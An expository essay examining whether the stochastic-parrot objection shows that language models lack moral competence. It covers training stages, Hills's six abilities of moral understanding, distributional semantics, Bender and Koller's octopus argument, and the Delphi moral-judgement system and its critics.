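# The Stochastic-Parrot Objection to Language Models' Moral Competence

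## What language models learn, and what moral competence would require

The stochastic-parrot objection is that a language model stitches together word patterns from its training text without grasping what they mean. Applied to ethics, the objection is that the model can recombine moral language, sometimes very well, but cannot grasp moral reasons. Bender, Gebru and colleagues coined the phrase in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper mostly about the risks of ever larger models that also contains a short argument about meaning. "Stochastic" means governed by probabilities. Judging the objection requires some knowledge of how developers build these models and a fairly exact idea of what it would mean to grasp a moral reason.

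### From predicting text to answering questions

A language model is a large neural network, in effect a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run a very large body of writing through the network. At each point, the training program compares the network's probabilities with the actual next token and adjusts the numbers slightly so that this token would have received a higher probability. Pretraining consists entirely of repeating this step. The writing includes sermons, advice columns, court judgments and many arguments, so a network that predicts it well must have learned a lot about what people say about promises and injuries. The dispute is over whether it has learned anything beyond what people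 say.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on training, calls the result a base model and notes that it continues a text rather than answering it. Given "Is it wrong to break a promise?", it may well produce four more questions in the same style, because questions often come in lists. It will continue a hateful rant just as readily. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a guide for researchers, attributes the misinformation and toxic text that base models produce to their being trained only to predict text.

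Post-training turns this predictor into something people can use. Developers usually begin by pairing instructions with good responses and training the network, by the same next-token method, to produce those responses. Next, people compare pairs of the model's answers and mark the one they prefer. In the standard version, developers use thousands of these comparisons to train a second network, the reward model, to predict what people will like, then adjust the language model so that its answers score higher. Another method, which takes less computation, skips the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. Finally, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as maths problems with known answers or code that must pass tests, and training strengthens whatever led to success.

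Moral questions, such as whether to break a promise, have no answer key, so most of what post-training directly teaches about morality probably comes from the examples and the ratings. Ratings reward answers that people like, and a well-written answer in the right tone can score well however the model arrived at it. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (2026), a study of 13 models, hypothesizes along these lines that post-training gives models the rhetoric of mature moral reasoning without the development that lies behind it in people, which it calls "moral ventriloquism." *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) draws a nearly opposite lesson from models that work through problems step by step. It argues that the parrot comparison no longer fits these models, even if they lack a complete understanding of the concepts involved. Both papers could be right, since a model might reason well about code but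 have learned only the style of moral reasoning.

"It just predicts the next word" describes pretraining, which is only one stage in making the models people talk to. "It has only ever seen text" is also out of date. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes an open model whose post-training covers text, images and video. In 2026, Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 5 on tasks that involve images, operating a computer and searching for information with tools.

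### The promise case, and two ways of getting it right

Suppose Ana has promised to drive a friend to the airport. On the way she finds an injured cyclist, with no one else near. If she stops, her friend will probably miss the flight. Someone describes the situation to a chatbot, which replies that Ana should stop and help, and phone her friend to explain. Nearly everyone would agree, but the reply alone doesn't show why the chatbot gave it.

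A moral reason is a consideration that counts morally for or against an action. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler 2025) adapts this definition from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. The cyclist's injury is a moral reason for Ana to stop, and her promise is a moral reason to drive on. The colour of the cyclist's jacket is no reason either way.

A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Haas and co-authors, from Google DeepMind and several universities, centers on the distinction between moral performance and moral competence. Moral performance is producing morally appropriate answers for whatever reason, while moral competence is producing them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. The chatbot's reply is moral performance. It would show competence if the injury and the empty road led to it, rather than, for example, a habit of recommending help whenever a stranger appears in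 a story. Joshua May, a philosopher and one of the co-authors, told UAB Reporter (2026), his university's news site, "You can perform well but not understand." *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) points out that ethics benchmarks also typically measure performance.

One reason to care how a model reaches good answers is that it helps predict what the model will do in new cases. Suppose two chatbots both tell Ana to stop, but one's answer depends on the stranger's injury and the other's depends on there being a stranger by the road. They will agree on every test case in which the stranger is hurt, so a developer who has only the scores cannot tell which of the two she has built. They will disagree on the first case in which the stranger is fine. This is roughly why Haas and co-authors wrote, in a passage that UAB Reporter quotes, that showing competence "is likely to be the best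 evidence for reliable moral performance at scale".

There is some experimental evidence for this worry. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabelling the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". Labels are morally irrelevant, so something besides moral reasons influenced those answers. Moral reasons may still have played a part, since a label might change the answer only when the options are closely balanced. But a model's score in one format is poor evidence of how it would score in another.

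The other reason is trust. May's example is a model that helps decide who gets an organ transplant. A hospital would want more than a good test record, because the next patient may differ from every patient in the tests, and because patients are owed some explanation of the basis for the decision. May doesn't believe current systems have moral competence, but he thinks future ones might. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* (2026) grants that deep philosophical questions remain about performance and competence, but argues that recent papers have overstated the empirical case against the models. Competence is hard to judge partly because a good imitation of moral reasoning can produce the same text as real moral reasoning. Haas and co-authors call this the facsimile problem.

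Some apparent disagreements about moral competence arise because people use the term differently. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, define it as the ability to act in accordance with moral principles, which a well-trained system might have without responding to any moral reason. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) describes it as a capacity to identify and evaluate morally relevant considerations, and distinguishes it from moral agency (whether a system can be responsible for what it does) and moral status (whether it matters morally in its own right). The parrot objection is aimed at competence in the stricter sense that Haas and co-authors use.

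### What it takes to understand why

The objection also uses the word "grasp", which means a bit more than responding to the right things. Semler imagines someone who follows a moral rulebook. This person picks out the moral reasons in a situation, gives each its due weight and acts accordingly, without understanding why the rules are as they are.

In *Moral Testimony and Moral Epistemology* (2009), the philosopher Alison Hills gave an influential account of what such a person lacks. She treats moral understanding as understanding why a moral claim is true, a starting point that most recent work shares, according to Dishaw's *The Object of Moral Understanding* (2024). Hills was interested in people who take their moral views from others. A student who hears from a reliable teacher that plagiarism is wrong because it is a kind of stealing may know that it is wrong, and even why, but be unable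 to do anything further with the thought. For Hills, understanding consists in being able to do those further things.

She lists six. Call the moral claim p and the reason for it q. In the promise case, p is that Ana should stop and help, and q is that the cyclist is hurt and no one else is there. The list also needs a similar case with its own claim and reason, p′ and q′. Let the cyclist be unhurt, and want only to ask the time. Now p′ is that Ana should drive on, and q′ is that nobody needs her help and her friend is counting on her. Someone who understands why p can:

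1. *Follow an explanation of why p that someone else gives.* A passenger tells Ana, "You have to stop, he's bleeding and there's nobody else on this road." The listener sees how this supports stopping, and would be puzzled if the passenger had mentioned the man's red jacket instead.
2. *Explain why p in their own words.* "A missed flight is a nuisance, but he could die out here" would do. The demand for one's own words is there because a memorised sentence would otherwise pass.
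3. *Draw the conclusion p from q.* They hear only that a cyclist is lying hurt on an empty road as Ana drives up, and work out that she should stop.
4. *Draw the conclusion p′ from q′.* They hear that the cyclist is fine and wants to know the time, and conclude that Ana should keep going, perhaps calling the time out of the window.
5. *Supply the right explanation q, given p.* They get the whole scene, with the weather and the jacket and the friend's luggage in it, and the verdict that Ana should stop. They pick out the injury and the empty road.
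6. *Supply the right explanation q′, given p′.* Told that Ana should drive on past the man who wants the time, they answer that nobody needs her and she has a promise to keep. "Strangers are not her problem" would fit the verdict and be the wrong reason.

A parrot should do best on the first two, since its training text is full of moral explanations to repeat and rephrase. The changed case is harder. If a collapsed hiker replaced the cyclist, the verdict would stay the same, and a system that links strangers by the road with stopping would pass. The man who asks the time is a better test because the scene looks much as before but the verdict flips. A fair test would also need changes that ought to make no difference. May's example is that deceit is no more acceptable on a Monday than on a Tuesday. Likewise, the day Ana's friend is flying shouldn't affect the verdict.

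Abilities come in degrees, so on this account moral understanding does too, and a model might have some of it. But the list may be incomplete, since it concerns the link between one claim and the reason for it, while Ana has two moral reasons that conflict. *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* divides moral reasoning into different abilities: spotting the relevant facts, seeing their moral bearing, weighing conflicting considerations and recommending an action that fits. Paulina Sliwa raises a deeper objection in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*. She takes moral understanding to be the ability to know right from wrong, and argues that Hills's conception is too narrow, partly because it cannot account for the importance of first-personal experience. If she is right, a system could have all six abilities on the list and still lack part of moral understanding. Semler, by contrast,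 accepts the list and holds that nothing on it requires consciousness.

The six abilities are also not enough for moral competence. People sometimes decide for one reason and then give a different, good reason for the decision. Similarly, a model could have every ability on Hills's list and still, on a particular occasion, tell Ana to stop because of how the question was laid out.

### Three questions inside one metaphor

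A parrot that says "stop and help him" means nothing by the words and has no idea why anyone should stop, and nobody would hold it to its advice. Because a parrot has all three failings, comparing a language model to one makes it easy to confuse three separate questions: whether the model's words mean anything, whether it grasps moral reasons, and whether others can hold it to what it says.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that a language model's training data consists only of linguistic form, which gives the model no access to what the forms mean. They later warn that synthetic text can enter conversations "without any person or entity being accountable for it". Their paper is not about moral reasons, so the charge that a model cannot grasp them extends the paper's more general claim that no language understanding is taking place.

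In people, a sentence's meaning, the speaker's understanding of it and the speaker's commitment to it often occur separately. A small child can read out "Ana should stop because the cyclist is hurt and alone", and the sentence has its ordinary English meaning even if the child understands little of it. An actor who speaks the same line on stage may understand exactly why it is true, but she has not advised anyone to do anything. A press officer can read out a statement he doesn't understand at all, and journalists will rightly hold him or his employer to it.

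Arguments about models often shift from one of these to another. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that language models neither evaluate reasons nor recognise them as reasons, and that they do not endorse their outputs as commitments. It concludes that there is no basis for holding them morally responsible. The claim about commitment could be true even if the claim about reasons is false. A model might follow the reasons in Ana's case as well as anyone and still be incapable of committing itself to the advice it gives.

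The three questions are partly connected. If words mean nothing at all to a model, it cannot be expressing a reason it has grasped when it writes "because the cyclist is hurt", and its display of Hills's six abilities, which a chatbot can show only in words, would be a very good imitation. If the words do mean something to the model, that still leaves open whether anything in it connects the man's injury with what Ana ought to do. Even a model that did connect them might be no more answerable for telling her to stop than the actor is.

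## What patterns of word use can carry

Whether a model's words mean anything depends partly on how much meaning anyone could get from text alone, without encountering the things it describes. Linguists were studying a version of this question by the 1950s. In *Distributional Structure* (1954), Zellig Harris pointed out that "oculist" and "eye-doctor" appear in almost all the same sentences, while "oculist" and "lawyer" do not. He proposed that differences in meaning generally go with differences in context. J. R. Firth's 1957 version is the one people quote: "You shall know a word by the company it keeps." This idea, now called the distributional hypothesis, is that words used in similar contexts have similar meanings, so patterns of use carry information about meaning.

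Defenders of the parrot objection can accept all of this. What they deny is that having information about meaning amounts to having the meaning.

### Counting a word's neighbours

Imagine someone who knows no English but can tell the printed words apart. She goes through a pile of English text and counts how often "lying", "cheating" and "helping" occur within a few words of "wrong", "blame" and "thank". Her counts (invented for the example) are:

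| | near "wrong" | near "blame" | near "thank" |
|---|---|---|---|
| lying | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| cheating | 7 | 5 | 1 |
| helping | 1 | 1 | 9 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that one can picture as an arrow. Two words keep similar company if their arrows point in nearly the same direction, and the usual measure of this is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u},\mathbf{v}) = \frac{u_1v_1+u_2v_2+u_3v_3}{\sqrt{u_1^2+u_2^2+u_3^2}\;\sqrt{v_1^2+v_2^2+v_3^2}}$$

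The top line multiplies the matching counts and adds up the results. The bottom line divides out the lengths of the arrows, so that a rare word can still match a common one. For lying and cheating this gives

$$\frac{8\cdot 7+6\cdot 5+1\cdot 1}{\sqrt{101}\;\sqrt{75}}=\frac{87}{87.03}\approx 1.00$$

and for lying and helping

$$\frac{8\cdot 1+6\cdot 1+1\cdot 9}{\sqrt{101}\;\sqrt{83}}=\frac{23}{91.56}\approx 0.25$$

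Counts are never negative, so the result always falls between 0 (no company in common) and 1 (the same company in the same proportions).

The counter doesn't know what any of the words mean, but she has found that lying goes with cheating and that helping is different from both. She has even picked up a little of the writers' morality, since the rows differ largely because people blame liars and thank helpers.

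Her table also misses a lot. Suppose "apologising" scores 7, 6 and 2, which is plausible because people apologise for wrongs and accept blame when they do. Its cosine with "lying" is 0.99, so the table barely distinguishes committing a wrong from making up for it. More columns would help with that, but they would help less with a sentence like "There is nothing wrong with lying to a murderer", which adds one to the same cell as "Lying is wrong" because the method ignores word order and negation. The figures also record only what people write. Text by swindlers who thank each other for a good lie would produce a different table, and counting words would not show which text was right about lying.

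### Vectors that depend on the sentence

Early language models were not much more sophisticated than the counter. *Language Models Model Language* (Borchmann, 2025) describes how the field moved on from them. An n-gram model estimates the probability of the next word from how often that word has followed the previous few. It treats every word as a separate symbol, so its counts from "Anna likes cats" don't help it predict "Lily loves dogs". Later models learned a vector for each word by predicting the word from its neighbours, and words that appeared near similar words ended up with similar vectors, much as in the table. But each word had only one vector, so "lying" had the same vector whether a witness was lying in court or an injured cyclist was lying in the road.

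In a current model, a word's vector depends on the sentence. Every token starts with a fixed vector, which then passes through dozens of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention computes how relevant each earlier token is to the current one and mixes information from the relevant ones into the current token's vector. After several layers, the vector for "lying" in "the witness was lying" is quite different from the one in "the injured cyclist was lying", and the model predicts different continuations, such as "under oath" for the first and "in the road" for the second. Word order and negation also affect the result. The network learns to track whatever relations between words help it predict the text, without programmers specifying them.

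An n-gram model stitches together word sequences from its training text. A current language model memorises some passages word for word, but most of what it learns in training is a way of computing with vectors, so that description fits it less well.

Borchmann goes further and argues that relations between words supply most of what we call meaning. On his view, using "justice" correctly takes only a mastery of its links with "fairness", "law", "crime" and thousands of other words, and whether this amounts to humanlike understanding is irrelevant. After all, nobody asks whether a calculator truly understands 1 + 2. The calculator is not much help here, though. It shows that a tool can be useful without understanding anything, which the parrot's defenders never denied. Also, Witold Mańczak, the linguist whose work Borchmann builds on, held that we have to take the meanings of some words as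 given, or else our definitions would go round in a circle. A model that has only text must get those meanings from somewhere too. (Inferentialists defend a more careful relational view, on which what counts is which claims support or exclude which others.)

### Bender and Koller's octopus

The best-known argument that relations between words never add up to meaning, however many of them a system learns, comes from Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*. It depends heavily on their definitions. Form is anything observable about language: marks on a page, bytes in a file, movements of the mouth or hands. Meaning is a relation,

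$$M \subseteq E \times I$$

that is, a set of pairs (*e*, *i*) in which *e* is an expression and *i* is a communicative intent, something a speaker can use *e* to get across. To understand an expression is to get from *e* to *i*.

They write conventional meaning, the part that stays constant across all of an expression's uses, as a second relation, *C* ⊆ *E* × *S*. Suppose Ana's friend, waiting with his suitcase, texts her "Are you close?" The conventional meaning *s* is a question about distance. The intent *i* is probably to get her to hurry. Ana works out *s* from her knowledge of English, then infers *i* from what she knows about her friend and his flight. Both relations connect expressions to something outside language, since the intent concerns a real airport and a real car, and the conventional meaning must be something one could check against the facts.

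Training text contains only *e*'s, with no *i*'s or *s*'s, so a system that learns only by predicting text gets no signal about how to pair *e*'s with either. More text doesn't help, because it only adds more *e*'s. Bender and Koller add that children don't learn language from form alone either. Dutch children who watched German television did not pick up German from it, and English-learning infants learned to distinguish Mandarin sounds from a live speaker but not from recordings. This is good evidence about children, but weaker evidence about a machine that reads far more text than anyone could hear in a lifetime.

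The octopus thought experiment illustrates the argument. Two English speakers, A and B, live alone on separate desert islands and send each other telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A hyper-intelligent octopus, O, taps the cable. O knows no English and can't see the islands, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies with great accuracy. Then O gets lonely, cuts the cable and starts answering A in B's place. O manages small talk well. Next, A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult and asks for B's opinion. O has no idea what a coconut or a rope is, but B used to answer similar messages with "Cool idea, great job!", so O sends that, and A is satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only a couple of sticks and begs for help making a weapon. O can't give useful help, because doing so would require knowing which things in the world the words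 refer to.

Bender and Koller tried the bear problem on GPT-2, a model OpenAI released in 2019. One answer was to punch the bear with a stick and then run to the store.

Bender and Koller claim both that O does not understand A's messages and that O will therefore get caught. They argue that because people keep finding new things to say, O would need to memorise infinitely many pairs of messages and replies, and sooner or later its replies will diverge from those of someone who knows what the words are about. But this assumes that a system that does not understand messages has to rely on memorised pairs. It might instead learn a general rule that produces the right reply to messages it has never seen.

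In a second thought experiment, closer to how developers train models now, Bender and Koller imagine training a model on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, a site where programmers share their work, without ever showing it a program running, and then asking it to execute one. They think this request is obviously unfair, and they use it to show that the text of a program doesn't include what the program does. Colleagues objected that GitHub is full of unit tests, short pieces of code that specify which output a program should give for which input. Bender and Koller conceded that a system could conceivably learn Java's meaning from these tests, but only if its developers had equipped it to recognise and interpret them, in which case it would be learning from more than form.

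By "language model" Bender and Koller mean a system trained only to predict text, and they say their argument does not cover systems that also learn from other signals. Post-training now supplies many such signals. A model rewarded when its code passes a test is learning something about what code does, and a model trained on captioned images is learning which words go with which pictures. Human ratings are a less clear case. They carry information about what people want from an answer, which is at least close to communicative intent, but a rater who picks the better of two replies hasn't told the model what anyone meant. The strict argument therefore applies to base models and leaves open whether today's chatbots have learned meaning.

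### The parrot and the Chinese Room

The octopus argument is mostly about learning. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* repeats it briefly and then discusses what happens when a person reads a model's text. When people talk, each keeps a rough picture of what the other knows, believes and is trying to do. We do the same with a stranger's writing, even if the picture is faulty. The paper claims that a language model writes with no communicative intent, no model of the world and no model of the reader's state of mind. The reasons it gives are that the training data never included sharing thoughts with a listener and that the machine has no ability to do so.

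If that is right, the reader supplies the coherence of the output. The paper reproduces a fluent biography of a Russian mercenary commander that GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, wrote in question-and-answer form. A reader takes it as someone's attempt to inform her because she takes all prose that way. According to the paper, a stochastic parrot produced it by "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms".

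The paper adds in a footnote that steering a model towards a style or topic doesn't give it communicative intent either. One test it offers for such intent is whether the system, or the organisation that runs it, is accountable for the truth of what the system produces. This test is slightly odd, because a company could accept legal responsibility for its chatbot's statements without changing anything inside the chatbot.

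The philosopher John Searle had told a similar story forty years earlier, in *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980). A man who knows no Chinese sits in a room, and people outside pass in questions written in Chinese. He looks up the shapes in a set of rules, copies out the shapes the rules prescribe, and passes them back. His answers are so good that the people outside take him for a native speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor the answers. Searle concluded that following a program for handling symbols is never enough for understanding.

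Bender and Koller cite Searle, but they expect their octopus to fail, whereas Searle grants that his man's answers are perfect. He therefore makes no prediction about how well a machine will perform. To judge whether the parrot objection has held up since 2021, we need to know which of these stories it resembles.

### What models were supposed to be unable to do

People mean different things when they call a model a stochastic parrot. Some mean that it replays sequences of words from its training text. Some mean that it relies on surface cues, which work on the usual tests but fail when the test changes. Others mean that it can't reason its way to anything that wasn't already in the text. These are all empirical claims that models only recombine their training text, and a capable enough model could refute them. Some people instead mean that nobody is trying to tell you anything when a model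 writes, so its words are meaningless however good they are. That is a conceptual claim about what meaning requires. And sometimes the complaint is that nobody is accountable for what the model writes, which is as much about the companies and laws around the model as about the model itself.

In 2020 there was decent evidence for the empirical claims. Bender and Koller describe experiments on BERT, a language model from Google. BERT did surprisingly well on a test of understanding arguments, but its score fell to chance when researchers added altered copies of the test items, each with one piece negated, so that particular words no longer gave the answer away. Another team wrote pairs of sentences that shared many words although one did not follow from the other. BERT scored well below chance on these pairs, apparently because it had learned to treat shared words as a sign that one sentence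 followed from the other.

Bender and Koller also gave GPT-2 the words "Three plus five equals" five times, and it continued with seven, six, ten and five, and once with no number. They concluded that simple arithmetic was beyond GPT-2 "and, we would argue, any pure LM". They thought this prediction followed from their theory, because doing a sum means connecting the words to something outside language, in this case numbers.

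The prediction failed almost immediately. Brown and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) that GPT-3, after a few worked examples in its prompt, got every two-digit addition in their test right and about 80% of the three-digit ones. GPT-3 was purely a language model in Bender and Koller's sense, so post-training can't explain this. Memorization can't explain much of it either, because the OpenAI team searched the training data for the test's three-digit additions and found fewer than 1% of them. It seems that predicting text well enough can teach a network something like a rule for adding. Arithmetic may be an especially favourable case, because so much of what there is to know about numbers is how they relate to one another, which isn't obviously true of coconuts. Still, a current chatbot told about the bear will advise A to back away slowly and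 not to run.

The next big change came with models that work step by step. *Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* argues that the parrot metaphor no longer fits them. Such a model tries a path, reads its own intermediate steps, finds an error and starts again. It gets new information from its own output, which a parrot does not do. A mathematical result also supports this view, since a network that may write out intermediate steps can solve a strictly larger class of problems than the same kind of network answering in one go. The paper also raises the concern that the metaphor has become dangerous, because people who think of a chatbot as a parrot will underestimate what it can do and may see less need to regulate it.

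The paper attributes the brittleness of these models' reasoning to a lack of grounding and common sense, but still counts it as reasoning. It also discusses Felin and Holweg's more pessimistic argument that a system with no experience of the world can't form causal expectations about it and so can't strictly deduce anything.

That argument is hard to reconcile with two AI-written proofs released on November 23, 2026, the first by Anthropic and the second by OpenAI. Both prove VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture that had been open since the late 1970s. It implies that the number of additions and multiplications needed to compute the permanent of a matrix, a sum like the determinant but without the minus signs, grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the matrix. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson discussed both proofs in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026). Both come in a version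 for Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. This is about as strict as deduction gets, and the models had no existing proof to repeat.

The result builds on known definitions and rules of inference, as does every proof by a human mathematician. One could still call it a recombination, but if "it only recombines" covers a solution to a problem that had defeated experts for over forty years, the description doesn't establish any limit on what models can do. The empirical version of the parrot objection is false as a general claim about current models, though it may well be true of particular tasks. Oh and Demberg found that relabelling the options changes models' answers to moral dilemmas, which looks a lot like BERT's trouble with surface cues, and a proof in complexity theory is no evidence that a model has overcome that problem.

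### Why better results don't settle the matter

Bender and Koller foresaw that part of their view would survive results like these. In 2020 some researchers were building translation systems using only separate piles of text in two languages, with no translated sentences to learn from. Bender and Koller argued that if such a system became as accurate as an ordinary one, this would show that accurate translation doesn't require understanding, not that a system can learn meaning from form. Similarly, one can say that if a system with no communicative intents proves a theorem, then proving theorems doesn't require such intents.

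The conceptual argument is roughly that to mean something by one's words is to use them with a communicative intent, and language models have no such intents, so they mean nothing by their words. The November proofs don't bear on either premise, and no other proof would. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to dispute a premise. Functionalists, for example, say that an intent is just an internal state that guides what a speaker says towards some effect on a listener, which makes it a factual question whether models have intents.

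Even if both premises are true, the argument shows at most that a chatbot doesn't mean anything by a sentence like "Ana should stop." On Bender and Koller's own account, the sentence has a conventional meaning in English, and it keeps that meaning when a chatbot prints it. The argument is also compatible with any performance, so it can't be a reason to expect a bad one. Someone who warns that a chatbot will give poor advice in an unfamiliar emergency *because* it is a stochastic parrot needs the empirical version of the objection, and has to defend it with evidence about emergencies.

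Bender's view has changed little. WHYY's *Artificial voices sound like us* reports her view that these systems do not reason or create but put information together on the basis of probability. In her encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) compares current chatbots with ELIZA, a program from 1966 that used simple rules to turn a statement like "You hate me" into "What makes you think I hate you?" The secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that he wouldn't see her conversations with it. Bender grants that large language models are more complex, but argues that they too fundamentally only manipulate linguistic form. To make sense of any text, we have to ask what its writer was trying to convey, so we imagine a mind behind it by reflex, even when there is none.

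She also doubts claims that models reason. She argues that such claims about models' abilities rest on scores on particular tests, and that they lack support without a theory of how a system gets its answers. People may be seeing reasoning where the system is only modelling which word forms tend to follow which. This is a fair complaint about many benchmarks. It works less well against a proof that Lean has checked, because the proof is correct whatever theory one has of the machine that wrote it (Bender was writing ten months before VP ≠ VNP was settled). "Modelling which word forms follow which" describes the task that pretraining sets, but it explains very little about how a network does that task. For sums, the best way to predict the next word form is to add.

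How much Bender's point about the imagined mind matters depends on what the reader wants from the text. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* calls a reader's grasp of implicit meaning an illusion if whatever produced the text meant nothing by it. That seems harmless for a proof, since the reader can check each step and learn that VP ≠ VNP whether or not anyone meant to tell her so. Advice is different, because when someone tells Ana that she should stop for the injured cyclist, she normally assumes that somebody has thought about her situation and concluded that she should. If a chatbot told her and Bender is right, nobody has, although the cyclist is just as badly hurt either way.

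## The objection applied to ethics

Bender and Koller's argument about form and meaning covers every subject at once. Someone could reject it for arithmetic, where models plainly do more than repeat, and still think that models have no grasp of right and wrong. The moral version of the objection therefore needs its own statement:

1. Training on text gives a model patterns in moral language, and nothing more.
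2. Those patterns do not include the reasons that make moral verdicts correct.
3. Moral competence requires responding to those reasons.
4. So a model trained on text lacks moral competence.

The words "and nothing more" are needed, because otherwise the model might pick up the reasons along with the patterns.

Premise 2 must mean that nothing in the training text shows a model which of the facts in a description make the verdict right. It can't just mean that the cyclist's injury, which is the moral reason, is absent from the text. The injury is absent from a phone call too, yet if Ana rings her friend and describes the man in the road, the friend can respond to his injury. The training text does contain many sentences like "You have to stop because he's hurt", but someone who holds premise 2 will say that these are just more patterns, in what people write after "because".

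Functionalists deny premise 1 because they think understanding consists in having internal states that play the right role, and a network trained to predict text may develop such states. Inferentialists deny premise 2 because they think the meaning of a moral claim lies in what supports it and what it rules out, and people's arguments are full of such links. Those who think that people make morality by discussing it also deny premise 2, but only for ethics. Other philosophers' views strengthen the argument. If moral concepts depend on experience of harm, that supports premise 2, and if moral judgement requires caring, premise 3 requires more than it seems to.

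Hardly anyone denies premise 3, since it follows from the strict definition of competence that Haas and co-authors use. Experiments can still count against the argument as a whole, because if a model trained on text responded to moral reasons, premise 1 or premise 2 would have to be false, even if nobody could tell which.

### Delphi

In October 2021 the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle put a system called Delphi online and let the public ask it about right and wrong. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), the paper that introduced Delphi, reports that people sent it more than four million queries.

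To build Delphi, the researchers took a Google language model that had already been trained further on common-sense questions and trained it on the Commonsense Norm Bank. This is a collection of 1.7 million judgements about everyday situations, made by crowdworkers who were mostly educated, white and American. Given a situation, Delphi produces a rating (good, bad or up to the individual) and a short comment such as "It's rude", but no explanation.

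The version published four years later, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), reports that Delphi's verdicts on new examples matched the crowdworkers' 92.8% of the time, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3 and 79.5% for GPT-4. Part of that gap probably arose because the other models lacked information about the kind of answer the test required, since GPT-3 rose to 82.8% when its prompt included some examples. Delphi reached 86.9% after training on only a thousandth of the Norm Bank, or about 1,700 judgements, which suggests that the network had learned most of what it needed before its moral training.

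Delphi also responded quite well when the details of a case changed. It rated killing a bear as wrong, killing a bear to save a child as okay, and killing a bear to please a child as wrong. A system that approved of anything done for a child would have failed the last case. Delphi called driving a friend to the airport in the morning "considerate", and doing so without bringing one's licence "irresponsible". The researchers wrote 259 such situations by adding context to simple actions. The added context always shifted Delphi's verdict in the same direction as people's, but the size of the shift also matched in only 74.5% of cases.

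Jiang and colleagues write that Delphi makes mistakes people rarely make, for example on the query "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Nautilus, a science magazine, noted that Delphi rated becoming a robot "bad" but becoming a cyborg "acceptable". According to an article for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute, it rated spending $15 million on Christmas presents for one's children as okay and spending $15 billion as wasteful. Visitors also easily got racist and sexist verdicts from the site, which added a disclaimer within days.

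These mistakes don't all have the same cause. Delphi labeled eating with the left hand in India normal, though many people there consider it offensive. An American who had never read about India might make the same mistake. The genocide case seems to fit the parrot objection better, because a pleasant phrase about jobs appears to have offset the word "genocide", which should have decided the answer.

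A third kind of error is harder to classify. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make statements such as "poor people have the right to own property", and Delphi disagreed with 1.3% of them. When they changed "have" to "should have", the figure fell to 0.2%. They take this to show that the model had learned something about people's aspirations. That seems plausible, because one can read "have the right" as a report on how the world treats poor people. If so, the small change in wording affected Delphi's verdicts by changing what the statements meant.

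### Predicting opinions and making judgements

Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022), in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*, argue that such a system would be unsafe at any accuracy. Their argument begins with what the training rewards. The data are *N* pairs, each with a situation *s* and a person's judgement *j*, and training adjusts the model to make this quantity small:

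$$-\sum_{n=1}^{N}\log p(j_n\mid s_n)$$

Here *p*(*j* | *s*) is the probability that the model gives to judgement *j* in situation *s*. If 70 out of 100 annotators would call an action rude, a perfectly trained model would give "It's rude" a probability of 70%. Its probabilities would match how common each judgement was among the annotators at the time, whether or not they were right. Talat and colleagues point out that in parts of Europe most people hold prejudiced views about Roma, and a model trained on their judgements could inherit those views.

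Talat and colleagues argue that Delphi made a moral judgement when it answered "It's rude," whatever its designers intended, and that the designers confused describing people's ethics with doing ethics. "Seventy percent of American crowdworkers call this rude" would have described opinion, and a poll like that can be useful as long as it is presented as one. The confusion shows in how the designers treat disagreement. Diverse and conflicting answers are desirable in a survey, but a guide to conduct built from conflicting answers will contradict itself.

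They also compare Delphi with a contest in which people guessed the weight of an ox and the average guess was almost exactly right. They think treating morality this way is a category error, because an ox has one weight that anyone can check and a moral question has no such answer. A weaker claim would have been enough. Averaging works for the ox because some people guess too high and others too low. Even if every moral question has a correct answer, averaging won't find it when most people are wrong in the same direction, as most people once were about slavery.

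Talat and colleagues also criticize the data. Delphi answered "you shouldn't" both to drinking coffee while pregnant and to drinking coffee as a Mormon, so it did not distinguish medical advice from religious rules. The descriptions are also so short that they leave out almost everything about the situation. They cite an experiment in which people chose differently when they faced a dilemma in virtual reality than when they read about it.

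The Delphi team partly concedes the objection in its reply. Jiang and colleagues describe Delphi as a system that predicts the judgements of a particular group of people, release the Norm Bank without endorsing its contents, and say that Delphi isn't ready to guide anyone's decisions. They defend the method by appealing to the philosopher John Rawls, who in 1951 proposed collecting many people's judgements about cases and looking for patterns in them. Rawls later added that principles must correct people's judgements, just as judgements must correct principles. The team regards Delphi as the first half of this procedure.

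They also tested the second half in two ways. They collected new judgements on queries Delphi had got wrong, many about race and gender, and retrained it, which cut its errors on human rights from 1.3% to 0.7%. Separately, they combined Delphi's verdicts with ten moral rules, such as "do not kill", from the philosopher Bernard Gert. A program broke each situation into parts, compared the verdicts on the parts with the rules, and looked for the overall verdict that left the fewest contradictions. This raised accuracy by 3.7% on deliberately difficult queries but lowered it by 2.0% on ordinary ones.

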